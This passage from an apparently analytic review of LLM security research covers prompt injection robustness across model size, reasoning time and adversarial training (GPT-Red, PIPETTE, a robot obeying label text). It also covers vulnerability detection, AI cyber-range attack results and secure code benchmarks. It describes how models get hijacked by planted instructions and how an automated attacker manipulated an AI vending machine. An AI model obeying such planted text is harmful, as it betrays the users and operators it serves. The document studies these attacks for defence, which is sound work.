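| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 99.6% | 3.3% | 0.62 |
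| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 95.7% | 8.0% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 90.0% | 98.2% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 95.9% | 95.4% | 0.72 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.8 billion | 4.3% | 5.5% | 0.66 |
| Flan-T5 | 3 billion | 4.4% | 3.0% | 0.69 |

The last column shows scores, from 0 to 1, for the top ten results of a separate search test. Ordinary keyword search scores 0.51.

The smallest Gemma-3 model looks safe mainly because it is bad at ranking. It ranks far worse than a keyword search, and it probably ignores planted instructions for the same reason that it handles its real ones poorly. Lack of ability cannot explain the difference between the models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, which rank almost equally well. The direct command succeeded 61% of the time against the smaller of the two and 96% against the larger, plausibly because the larger model is better at following instructions, including those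 it should ignore.

Testing only a few model sizes can be misleading. Under the new criterion, robustness increases from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up, but decreases from 8 to 14 billion parameters. The size scan in *Readable Before Actionable* also found no steady benefit from size.

Yin and colleagues then planted instructions in the irrelevant documents of a complete search. Better rankers have more quality to lose, so the fairest comparison is the share of its quality each model lost. Averaged over both kinds of instruction, the five Qwen3 models lost 55%, 52%, 64%, 74% and 66%, from smallest to largest. The larger models still did worse, but the trend is weaker than in the raw losses.

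Flan-T5 resisted almost every attack and also ranked well. It is an *encoder–decoder* model, in which one part reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. Most current language models are *decoder-only*, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Yin and colleagues suggest that two-way reading and the way it learned from text help Flan-T5 spot a passage that doesn't fit.

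The comparison can't prove that the architecture is responsible, because Flan-T5 was also trained differently. When the researchers asked it to order a whole list, it failed to produce a valid answer even without an attack. It may resist planted instructions partly because it follows fewer kinds of instructions. Flan-T5 still receives instructions and data as one text, so its design doesn't guarantee that it will resist planted instructions.

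The *mixture-of-experts* model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, was about as vulnerable as the ordinary model of similar size. Attacks succeeded against it 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model.

### "Bigger Is Safer" and the robot that obeyed a label

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, present a theorem that seems to contradict these results. It concerns *in-context learning*, in which a model sees a few solved examples in its prompt and works out how to solve the next one. An attacker may shift the tasks away from those the model expects, by a distance of at most ρ. The theorem then limits the average error:

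worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + *C*₁ρ√(*d*/*m*) + *C*₂ρ²/√*N* + a term of order 1/*N*

*N* is the number of examples in the prompt, *d* is the number of values that define a task, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. Model size is represented by *m*, the width of the model's attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on others. If the first added term dominates, the shift a model can tolerate for the same increase in error is proportional to √*m*, so a model with heads four times as wide could tolerate twice the shift.

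A larger model improves the guarantee only up to a point, because the term *C*₂ρ²/√*N* does not contain *m*. If the error may rise by at most ε, this term alone limits the guaranteed ρ to √(ε√*N*/*C*₂), and only more examples raise that limit. The theorem is an upper bound on error, so it gives larger models a better guarantee but does not prove that smaller models actually do worse.

The proof assumes a setting very different from that of an email agent. The model has a single layer with simplified attention and is trained to its optimum, and every task is to fit a linear relationship to numbers drawn from a bell curve. The crucial factor √(*d*/*m*) comes from an assumption about how attention heads scale.

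Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 21 real models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The models classified text as safe or unsafe after seeing labelled examples, some of them mislabelled. The researchers estimated what share of the labels they could flip before accuracy fell below 70%. With eight examples, that share was 44%, 51% and 59% for the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The increase stopped there. With four examples, the share was slightly lower for the model with 7 billion parameters (57%) than for the one with 3 billion (60%).

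The 70% threshold favours accurate models, because a model that starts at 72% can lose only two points before it falls below the threshold. Across the 21 models, accuracy without wrong labels had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of wrong labels a model tolerated. The experiment therefore shows that competent models cope better with bad examples, but it does not test whether they obey planted commands.

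*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested planted commands on a simulated robot. A camera reads the label on an object, and a language model decides from that text whether the robot should move to zone A or zone B. One attack text openly told the robot to ignore its earlier instruction, and two others imitated the formatting of system messages.

| Model | Parameters | Open override | First imitation | Second imitation |
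|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3 | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion per token) | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Each rate comes from 100 runs of the same text, at a setting that makes the model answer almost identically each time, so the results depend on only three texts. The robot's legitimate command also arrived on the label, so a model that followed the later of two instructions may have taken it as a correction. Dorzhiev warns that the models differ in family, training and provider as well as size, and concludes only that size alone does not make a model robust.

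The two findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. A larger model may more reliably learn a rule from examples with some wrong labels, and also more reliably carry out a clear command from an attacker. One counterexample refutes the claim that a larger model is always more robust, but it cannot refute a tendency among models that are otherwise alike.

### Longer thinking helps when the rule is clear

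Thinking time is easier to isolate than size, because a researcher can give the same model more or less of it. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues did this with o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. They gave the models no adversarial training for the test tasks.

In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything between two markers. The attacker could write anything there except the closing marker, with goals such as making the model answer 42. In another task, the model searched a web page that contained planted instructions. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as thinking time grew. Sometimes it rose at first, possibly because the model needs a little thinking to follow the attacker's instruction at all.

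Longer thinking did not reliably help against requests for harmful information. Attackers could often word a request so that the rules did not clearly allow or forbid an answer, and extra reasoning cannot resolve that ambiguity.

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a safe response. The model must tell the parts of its input apart, rules must exist for what is allowed, the model must know those rules, and it must apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that thinking helps only with the fourth condition. The email agent often fails the first. The marked arithmetic problems did not require the model to work out which text to distrust.

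Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed the main result on 12 open models. They raised the limit on reasoning tokens from 100 to 16,000. A model that reached the limit had to answer at once, and one that stopped early was prompted to continue. The share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success rate at keeping a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Robustness to harmful requests hardly changed, as in the OpenAI study.

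The prompt told the models not to follow any other instructions in the data. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to this rule, because longer thinking made the models more likely to notice and apply it.

The result reversed when the researchers examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. As thinking time increased, the share of cases in which one 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning stayed free of malicious content fell from about 90% to below 20%. Every token is another chance to reveal a secret, so the risk grows as it does with repeated attacks. A 0.01% chance per token becomes about 1% over 100 tokens and about 80% over 16,000.

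How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret has leaked as soon as it appears in reasoning that the attacker can read, but a planted instruction in the reasoning may do no harm if the final answer ignores it. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution, because many agents call tools while they reason, and a harmful call takes effect before the final answer.

How much thinking time improves robustness also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes attacks on a model that reads images. More thinking barely helped until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes the image, after which it made the model considerably more robust. A model that misreads its input gains little from reasoning about it for longer. Differences in training may also explain why thinking helped some released agents in one kind of work and harmed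 them in another.

### How GPT-Red trains attacker and defender together

GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also used in training GPT-6 Astra, is an example of adversarial training on a very large scale. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that it was trained with about as much computation as some of the company's largest post-training runs, which follow the initial training on text.

Training starts with a set of simulated situations. Each one specifies which part of the input GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red writes an attack, receives the defending model's response, and revises the attack. It receives a reward when it causes a real failure, such as the defender following a planted instruction.

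The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, because a defender rewarded only for resisting could score well by refusing to do anything. Training updates the attacker, GPT-Red, and the defenders at the same time. As the defenders get better, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to generate planted instructions for training GPT-5.6. The company doesn't let outsiders use GPT-Red.

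The results leave little doubt that GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office after rehearsing on a simulated version. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the machine order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

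It is harder to judge how much safer the training made the defenders. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI tested Sol in situations it had kept out of training, but used the same attacker that had helped train Sol. The result shows that Sol's resistance carries over to new situations, but the test didn't measure whether it carries over to new attackers.

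A type of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on Sol. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered it, so this improvement, too, was against a known attacker. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, but OpenAI does not say who wrote those attacks.

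Gray Swan's attacks are closer to an independent test, and Sol did hardly better on them than GPT-5.5. This is a reason to doubt that the large improvements in OpenAI's own tests will carry over to other attackers. It doesn't mean the training failed, because GPT-5.5 had also trained against earlier versions of the attacker, and Gray Swan tested instructions planted in content rather than direct ones.

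OpenAI also reports that the model kept its ordinary abilities and did not refuse legitimate requests more often. If outside tests confirm this, it would be an advance over adversarial training that makes agents less useful.

### When more training attacks add little

Training an attacker to succeed does not in itself encourage it to find new strategies. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* had already noted that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how this repetition affects the defender.

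The researchers ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% of the tasks and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested them on 40 other tasks with three unfamiliar attack methods. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with two ways of training, one by trial and error and the other by imitating recorded examples of correct behaviour.

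| Model and training | Attacks from | Highest attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trial and error | RL-Hammer | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trial and error | PISmith | 47.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | RL-Hammer | 15.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | PISmith | 12.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trial and error | RL-Hammer | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trial and error | PISmith | 27.5% | 25.8% |
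| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | RL-Hammer | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | PISmith | 20.0% | 16.5% |

In three of the four comparisons, the model trained on the larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) leads with this result, but it is weaker than it sounds. Two of the three differences are only one or two tasks out of 40, and Llama's two collections were almost the same size, with 1,783 and 1,671 attacks.

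The remaining difference is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. A simple calculation puts the 95% interval for this difference at about −1 to 41 percentage points, so chance could just about explain it. The model that attackers hijacked less often also completed fewer ordinary tasks, which may account for part of its apparent safety. As Zorz points out, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be for tasks not chosen this way.

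The experiment shows convincingly that thousands of extra attacks need not make a model safer. Some direct evidence also suggests that repetition is the reason. He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details of the task. A program reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring techniques. The researchers then scored how well that list explained a separate set of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

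For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off early near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two measurements. Both programs kept finding successful attacks, but most seem to have been new wordings of familiar techniques. Both have features meant to encourage variety, but these act on the wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

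PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives its attacker an additional reward:

reward = success × (1 − explained share)

*Success* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, and the explained share is how fully earlier techniques account for the attack. An attack that works by a familiar technique gets almost no extra reward. With this reward, the score on the separate attacks reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama.

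Attackers who rewrote their instructions about 250 times per task succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against three models trained with PIPETTE. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. These results are good, but they come from PIPETTE's designers, and the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters.

The finding may not apply to GPT-Red. RL-Hammer and PISmith attacked a model that never changed, so a technique that worked once kept working. GPT-Red's opponents learn during training, which should push it towards new techniques. But OpenAI has published no measure of how varied GPT-Red's attacks are, and the number of attacks wouldn't show how varied they are.

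### Which gains survive a new attacker

Targeted training has the largest and clearest effect. In the classifier experiments, it cut attack success by more than 70 percentage points without changing the model's size, while making the model fifty times larger sometimes did not help. Vulnerability to familiar attacks therefore depends mostly on how a model is trained.

Size improves robustness mainly by making adversarial training more effective. A larger model needs fewer examples and is better at handling attacks that differ slightly from those it has seen. Without adversarial training, a larger model may be safer, equally vulnerable or, as with the rankers, easier to fool. Gains from thinking time are better evidence of a capability limit, because the model's parameters stay the same, but they depend on a clear rule and on the model's ability to tell which text the rule covers.

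The very low failure rates for GPT-Red's opponents and for PIPETTE hold only against the attackers tested. None of these experiments shows whether the failure rate against new attackers would reach zero or level off above it. A company that sees such a rate in a vendor's report should ask who wrote the attacks, and whether the same person or program supplied the training data.

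## Finding vulnerabilities and writing secure code

Even with no attacker involved, a language model can miss a flaw in a program it reviews or introduce one in a program it writes. Early assessments of both skills were harsh. Newer models are better at finding flaws, so much of the early assessment of that skill is out of date, although some of the same weaknesses have appeared in recent tests. For writing secure code, results in the best-known series of tests have barely changed, but those tests partly measure what models do by default rather than what they can do.

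### What GPT-4 got wrong in 2023

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, tested eight models on 228 pieces of code. They wrote 48 by hand, in pairs of a flawed program and its repaired version. Another 30 came from real projects such as Linux, before and after the repair of 15 publicly registered vulnerabilities. The other 150 were altered copies of the hand-written programs. On the pairs, a model that calls everything vulnerable finds every flaw but scores only 50%.

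On the hand-written programs, GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. It judged 27 of 48 programs correctly with the simplest prompt, and 43 when the prompt included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. On the real code, every model gave several wrong answers, and the models often classified repaired versions as vulnerable.

The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked about one memory flaw ten times, with the randomness setting at zero. GPT-4 found the flaw eight times when the prompt called it a helpful assistant and twice when called a security expert.

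In the best-known finding, renaming functions and variables or adding library functions led to wrong answers in 17% of cases for GPT-4 and 26% for Google's PaLM 2. With GPT-4's best prompt containing worked examples, none of 84 copies with random names, blank space or useless code turned a right answer wrong. But 5 of 9 answers went wrong when the added code included a function that normally makes input safe, used in a way that left the flaw in place. Better prompting had made GPT-4 much less sensitive to meaningless changes, but a function name that suggested safety could still mislead it.

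All the models also failed on a harder program that used a parameterised query to prevent SQL injection. One function prepared the command and the values, and another passed them to the database separately. GPT-4 classified the program as vulnerable because it did not track the values from one function to the next.

Ullah and colleagues did not claim that these limits are permanent. Their paper's title ends in "(Yet?)", and they released their test so that others could run it on later models.

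### Which of the old faults researchers have retested

Running the same test today would provide little evidence, because the programs have been public for years and newer models may have memorised them. Ullah and colleagues chose vulnerabilities from 2023 to avoid this problem. Other datasets have different faults. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites a study of widely used vulnerability datasets in which 20% to 71% of the labels were wrong and 17% to 99% of the samples were duplicates.

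The closest thing to a retest of the renaming result is a December 2025 survey of AI coding tools, also titled *SoK* but unrelated to the survey of prompt injection. In its tests, renaming and fake safety functions misled all six language models. A model's accuracy on unaltered code did not predict how well it withstood the changes.

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that models that reason before answering did better on plain code, but their performance dropped more when the code was obfuscated. Some kinds of obfuscation even improved detection, apparently because they removed misleading cues. At the end of 2025, higher accuracy had not made models more robust to obfuscation. This is evidence against a simple capability limit, although neither study compared models that differ only in size.

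These experiments mostly concern small programs. *Beyond True or False* (2026) explains that an automatic change can alter the flaw itself in a real project, so it applied its 26 kinds of change to short textbook examples. Few experiments have yet tested whether a new variable name would mislead a 2026 agent working on a large project.

Models also still flag sound code as flawed. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports a May 2026 test of models on about 150 code samples, roughly half of them flawed.

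| Model | Flawed samples caught | Sound samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% |

The top score in this test went to a specialised model that the paper appears to promote, so the general models may not have been tested at their best. Part of the spread in scores also reflects how readily each model reports a flaw, rather than its skill. Sonnet catches more flaws than Codex but raises nearly three times as many false alarms.

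GPT-5.4 was right on 71% of these samples, while GPT-4 was right on 90% of the hand-written programs in 2023. The programs and prompts differ, so these results don't show that GPT-5.4 is the weaker model.

Newer results on real projects are clearly better than older ones. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models, all inside the same scanning program, on 95 registered vulnerabilities in eight code repositories. A finding counted only if it identified the registered vulnerability itself, not just the right file or type of flaw. The best result was 65 of 95, after four passes over the code, and six of the ten model families found at least 50.

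*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests whether a model can turn a report of a known bug into a working proof of concept, an input that triggers the bug. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, succeeded in 58% of cases, while open models did poorly. The work also uncovered three vulnerabilities in the engines that run JavaScript in browsers, and Google paid a $20,000 reward for one of them.

Memorised answers may have raised these rates, and models still miss many flaws. The best of 21 models tested on Appen's *Security Benchmark* found 62% of its 141 human-confirmed flaws.

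### From reading code to attacking a network

The most striking results come from tests in which a model acts instead of giving a verdict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a whole attack. One range imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

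A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 26% to 88% and 7% to 65%, so the difference could be due to chance. The newer version also finished AISI's other range, a simulated industrial plant that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

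Both ranges are easier than a real target in important ways. The agent starts with network access, and nobody defends the network. AISI does not claim that the results carry over to defended systems.

Irregular, a company that tests models on private security tasks, saw a similar jump earlier. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the leading models scored near zero on its hardest tasks until the middle of 2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. These tasks require an agent to combine several vulnerabilities or work out an undocumented protocol. Because the tasks are private, memorised answers are less likely to explain the improvement than they are for Cybench, a public set of tasks on which the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025.

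Irregular still saw a gap between puzzles and real intrusions. Models lost track of the network, drifted from the goal over long sequences of actions and failed to abandon dead ends, so long chains of steps formed "an effective barrier". Irregular's warning against relying on that barrier proved justified about half a year later, when two models completed a 32-step chain.

Neither AISI nor Irregular retested the faults found in 2023 by checking whether renaming a variable would mislead the model. An agent that can run a program can discover that it has misread the code and try something else, whereas the models in the 2023 test gave an answer and stopped. Agents may therefore succeed at finding flaws while still having the old weakness in reading code. Some inconsistency certainly remains, since the same model finished the same network six times and failed four times. This inconsistency matters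 less when one success is enough and someone can confirm it.

### A better model, more tokens or better tools

Several things improved at once over these years. A few comparisons hold some of them constant:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, from 10 to 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 on the industrial range | 0.1 of 7 steps on average | 1.4 of 7 steps |
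| Limit of 2.5 million tokens lifted | GPT-5.5 on one task that takes experts over eight hours | Failed some attempts | Solved every attempt |
| The version of Claude Mythos Preview | The industrial range | Never finished | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Models, training data and tools together | Irregular's hardest tasks | Near zero | About 60% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. With no change to the model, ten times the computing budget took Opus 4.6 just over one step further. This was not enough to finish the course, which a stronger model did.

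AISI's clearest evidence about models comes from a set of shorter tasks, on which every model gets the same budget of 2.5 million tokens and the same simple agent program. For each model, AISI estimates how long a task can be, in an expert's working time, before the model's success rate drops below 80%. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the set can no longer measure the limit of its ability.

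The budget and the program were held constant, so those gains came from the models. Size alone doesn't explain them, because developers also changed the training. The newest models can do more than the fixed budget shows, since AISI finds that they benefit most from extra tokens.

Irregular's rise is harder to attribute to separate causes. Each point in its series combines the models and tools of that moment, and the company credits better reasoning, better training data and better software around the model. Which of these mattered most is important for forecasting the next model's ability, though it may not matter to a defender, because people using the old model can already benefit from better tools.

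The results suggest that models fail to find vulnerabilities mostly because of a capability limit, made worse by poor elicitation. No model will ever judge every possible program correctly, because the problem is undecidable, but the programs in these tests are far from that limit.

### The claim that models "never will" understand security

TechRadar's *AI models can’t fully understand security* (March 2026) makes a more absolute claim about secure code, adding in its headline that "they never will". The writer is the chief technology officer of Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the article recommends automatically checking everything a model writes, which is close to what Veracode sells.

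The article gives several reasons why models write insecure code. They learn from public code, much of it insecure, and nobody has labelled which parts are safe. They cannot take in enough of a large system to tell which data is dangerous. They also mix instructions with data. Above all, developers ask for a function without mentioning security, leaving the model to choose between a safe and an unsafe way to write it.

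None of these reasons justifies the word "never". Unlabelled examples are a training problem, and developers can label them or reward secure answers. The amount of text a model can take in has grown and may keep growing. Mixing instructions and data lets attackers hijack a model, but it does not explain why a model writes an unsafe database query for an honest user. The article's text also makes a narrower claim than its headline, because it refers to models "in their current state". The point about developers who don't state their security requirements is the strongest, but it describes a problem with the request rather than with the model's understanding.

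### Veracode's flat average

The claim is based on real test results. Veracode has given more than 100 models the same kind of test, with 80 tasks in four programming languages. In each task, the model writes code that it could make secure or insecure. The first report, covered in Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), found insecure code in 45% of cases. A year and many models later, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the figure at 44%.

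| Group | Average share of tasks with secure code |
|---|---|
| All models, first report | 55% |
| All models, 2026 | 56% |
| Large models | 53% |
| Medium models | 51% |
| Small models | 51% |
| Models that reason first | 56% |
| Models that do not | 51% |
| General models | 52% |
| Models specialised in coding | 51% |
| Best model, GPT-5.5 | 68% |

In Veracode's results, a model's size and specialisation in code make almost no difference to how secure its code is. That is good evidence against the idea that making models larger will be enough to make their code secure. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the models in each group also differ in training. Groups averaging 51% to 53% cannot have an overall average of 56%, so Veracode must have calculated some of these averages from different sets of models, and gaps of two or three points mean little.

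An average over all models can also stay flat while the best ones improve, if each round adds many weak models. Six of the 11 new models Veracode tested in the 2026 round scored between 50% and 53%, far behind GPT-5.5.

The results by type of flaw explain why so many models score near 50%. On average, models wrote secure code in 83% of the tasks about SQL injection and 87% of those about cryptography. They managed only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which a website passes an attacker's script to other visitors, and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker plants false entries in a program's records. If each of the four types has 20 tasks, a model that gets every SQL injection and cryptography task right and all the others wrong scores exactly 50%. The typical model's score thus reflects that it usually avoids two kinds of flaw and rarely avoids the other two, rather than having an even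 chance on each task.

GPT-5.5 scored 68%. Under the same assumption, even if it made no mistakes on SQL injection and cryptography, it must have written secure code in at least 36% of the remaining tasks, more than twice the average. The weak categories are hard for current models, but this result shows that they can sometimes write secure code there.

The difference between the categories probably comes from context. A model can learn to always use parameterised queries, because they are safe for any value. To prevent cross-site scripting or log injection, a programmer has to notice that a value may come from an untrusted source, then add a step that the program would run without. Veracode also identifies the flow of data through a program as the likely cause. Sometimes the excerpt given to the model does not show whether another part of the program has already cleaned the value. As with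 the forged request for a new bank account, the model then lacks a fact, although a cautious programmer would clean the value anyway.

Veracode contrasts models' flat security results with their syntax, which is now correct almost every time. But code with correct syntax can still do the wrong thing. Finding out whether models are learning to write working code faster than secure code requires testing the same programs for both function and security.

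### Programs that work and programs that are safe

*BaxBench* (2025) tests whether models can write secure *backends*, the parts of web applications that run on the server. It combines 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks, for 392 tasks. Each program has to pass functional tests and then withstand real attacks, so the result does not depend on anyone's reading of the code. In early 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a working program in 62% of tasks. On average, the researchers could break into about half of each model's working programs.

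Models' ability to write working applications has grown quickly since then. In November 2026, the leading models scored about 90% or more on Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1* (2026), which tests whether agents can build web applications from scratch but not whether those applications are secure.

The gap between working code and secure code is larger when agents repair or change existing projects. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* ranks 21 combinations of model and agent program on tasks from real software. The best score for working code is 84.9%, and the best for secure code is 24%. Endor Labs also sells code security, but its staff have lowered scores that looked too good. In June, Compagna (2026) found that some agents had recalled the published repair from training or found hints left in their workspace. The gap remained after corrections.

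On the same benchmark, Endor Labs ran GPT-5.5 in two agent programs. In Codex, it produced working code in 62.6% of tasks and secure code in 22.4%. In Cursor, the figures were 84.9% and 24.0%. Cursor's advantage was therefore about 22 percentage points for working code but less than 2 for secure code. Tools that help an agent get its code to run do little to make that code secure if the agent isn't checking for security.

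### An unstated requirement or a missing skill

Suppose the company asks a model for a web page where customers can leave comments. Many programs would satisfy that request, including some that let a comment run a script in other visitors' browsers. The model may write one of these because it can't make the page safe, or because it can but didn't treat safety as part of the request.

A tester can tell these apart by stating the requirement and changing nothing else, as in the test with the phone call to the supplier. With *i*₀ as the insecure share without a reminder and *i*₁ as the share with one, the part of the failure that silence accounts for is

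(*i*₀ − *i*₁) / *i*₀

*BaxBench* was built for this comparison. It uses a plain request, a request with a general reminder to follow good security practice, and a request with an "oracle" reminder that lists the weaknesses the tests will look for. The first results already indicated that models could write safer code but did not consider security unless told to.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) repeated part of the test in October 2026. It compared the plain request with the oracle reminder and with the researchers' own tool, which gives the model a list of security requirements. It used two popular Python frameworks, FastAPI and Flask, and 28 applications per run. The table shows how many of the working programs withstood the attacks.

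| Set-up | No reminder | Requirements supplied | Oracle reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request, FastAPI | 17 of 26 (65%) | 18 of 21 (86%) | 23 of 27 (85%) |
| Agent, FastAPI | 16 of 23 (70%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| Agent, Flask | 18 of 24 (75%) | 16 of 19 (84%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

In the three runs combined, 30% of the working programs were insecure without a reminder and 13% with the oracle reminder. By the formula, the lack of a reminder accounts for a little over half of the failures. This estimate is rough because the runs are small and reuse the same applications. It is also probably too high for ordinary use, since the oracle reminder names the weaknesses and so gives away part of the answer. *BaxBench* describes that reminder as an unrealistic upper bound.

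With the requirements supplied, 58 of 84 programs worked, compared with 73 without them. The number that both worked and withstood the attacks went from 51 to 49. The oracle reminder raised that number to 58, but in the Flask run it fell from 18 to 15. A company that measured security only among working programs would think the list of requirements had helped a lot, even though it produced no additional usable programs. Perhaps the extra security code broke some functions. Writing a program that is both secure and working is harder than achieving either alone, and part of the remaining failure seems to come from a missing skill.

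Even without a reminder, these results are better than the first ones, in which attackers could break about half of the working programs. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the early figure averages over many models and all 14 frameworks, including unpopular ones in which models do worse.

Different unstated requirements need different remedies. Any competent programmer knows that a comment page must not run scripts that visitors post, even if the client doesn't mention it. A model that omits this protection has a bad default, which its developer could change by rewarding secure code in training even when the request doesn't mention security. The omission would then be a training limit, which would explain why model size has so little effect on Veracode's averages while one model scores well above the rest.

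Some security requirements are known only inside the company. If customers upload signed contracts, the model cannot know whether a sales manager may open all of them or only those of her own clients. Either rule can be correct, and a program that enforces the wrong one is insecure however well the model writes it. This failure is structural until someone changes the task by stating the rule in the request or having the agent ask for it before writing code.

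## Checking what a model reports

When a company has a model review its code, someone has to check which of the model's claims are true. An engineer can confirm that a bug exists by running a proof of concept that triggers it. Tests can only partly confirm that a patch fixes the bug, and they cannot show that a program has no such bug.

### Bugs, patches and clean bills of health

Suppose a model reports that a company's customer database crashes when someone enters a very long name, and supplies a 300-character name as a proof of concept. If an engineer enters the name and the database crashes, the bug exists, even if the model explained it poorly. If nothing happens, the engineer has learned much less, because a different name might still cause a crash.

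The model then proposes a patch. The engineer can enter the same name again, run the program's existing tests to see whether anything else broke, and try a few other long names. A bad patch can still pass these checks. For example, a patch that rejects only names of exactly 300 characters stops the proof of concept, but a name of 301 characters would still crash the database. More tests make such a mistake less likely to go unnoticed, but they cover only the inputs that someone thought to try.

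A claim that a program lacks a particular bug covers every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a particular program lacks a precisely defined bug, but no method works for every program.

The open-source software curl transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of its code in May by Anthropic's Mythos model, which reported "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found." In October the project fixed a flaw that let a malicious server corrupt the memory of a computer uploading a file to it. Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2* gives the affected versions as 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, and the scan took place between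 the releases of 8.20.0 and 8.21.0. The flaw was therefore already present during the scan, in a part of the code that Mythos listed as covered. The report was true, since Mythos had found no such flaws, but it did not guarantee that the code had none.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real flaws are rare. Suppose 10 of a program's 1,000 functions are vulnerable, and a detector catches 90% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It produces 9 true reports and about 50 false ones, so only 15% of its reports are true. In general,

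share of reports that are true = *s* · *π* / (*s* · *π* + *f* · (1 − *π*))

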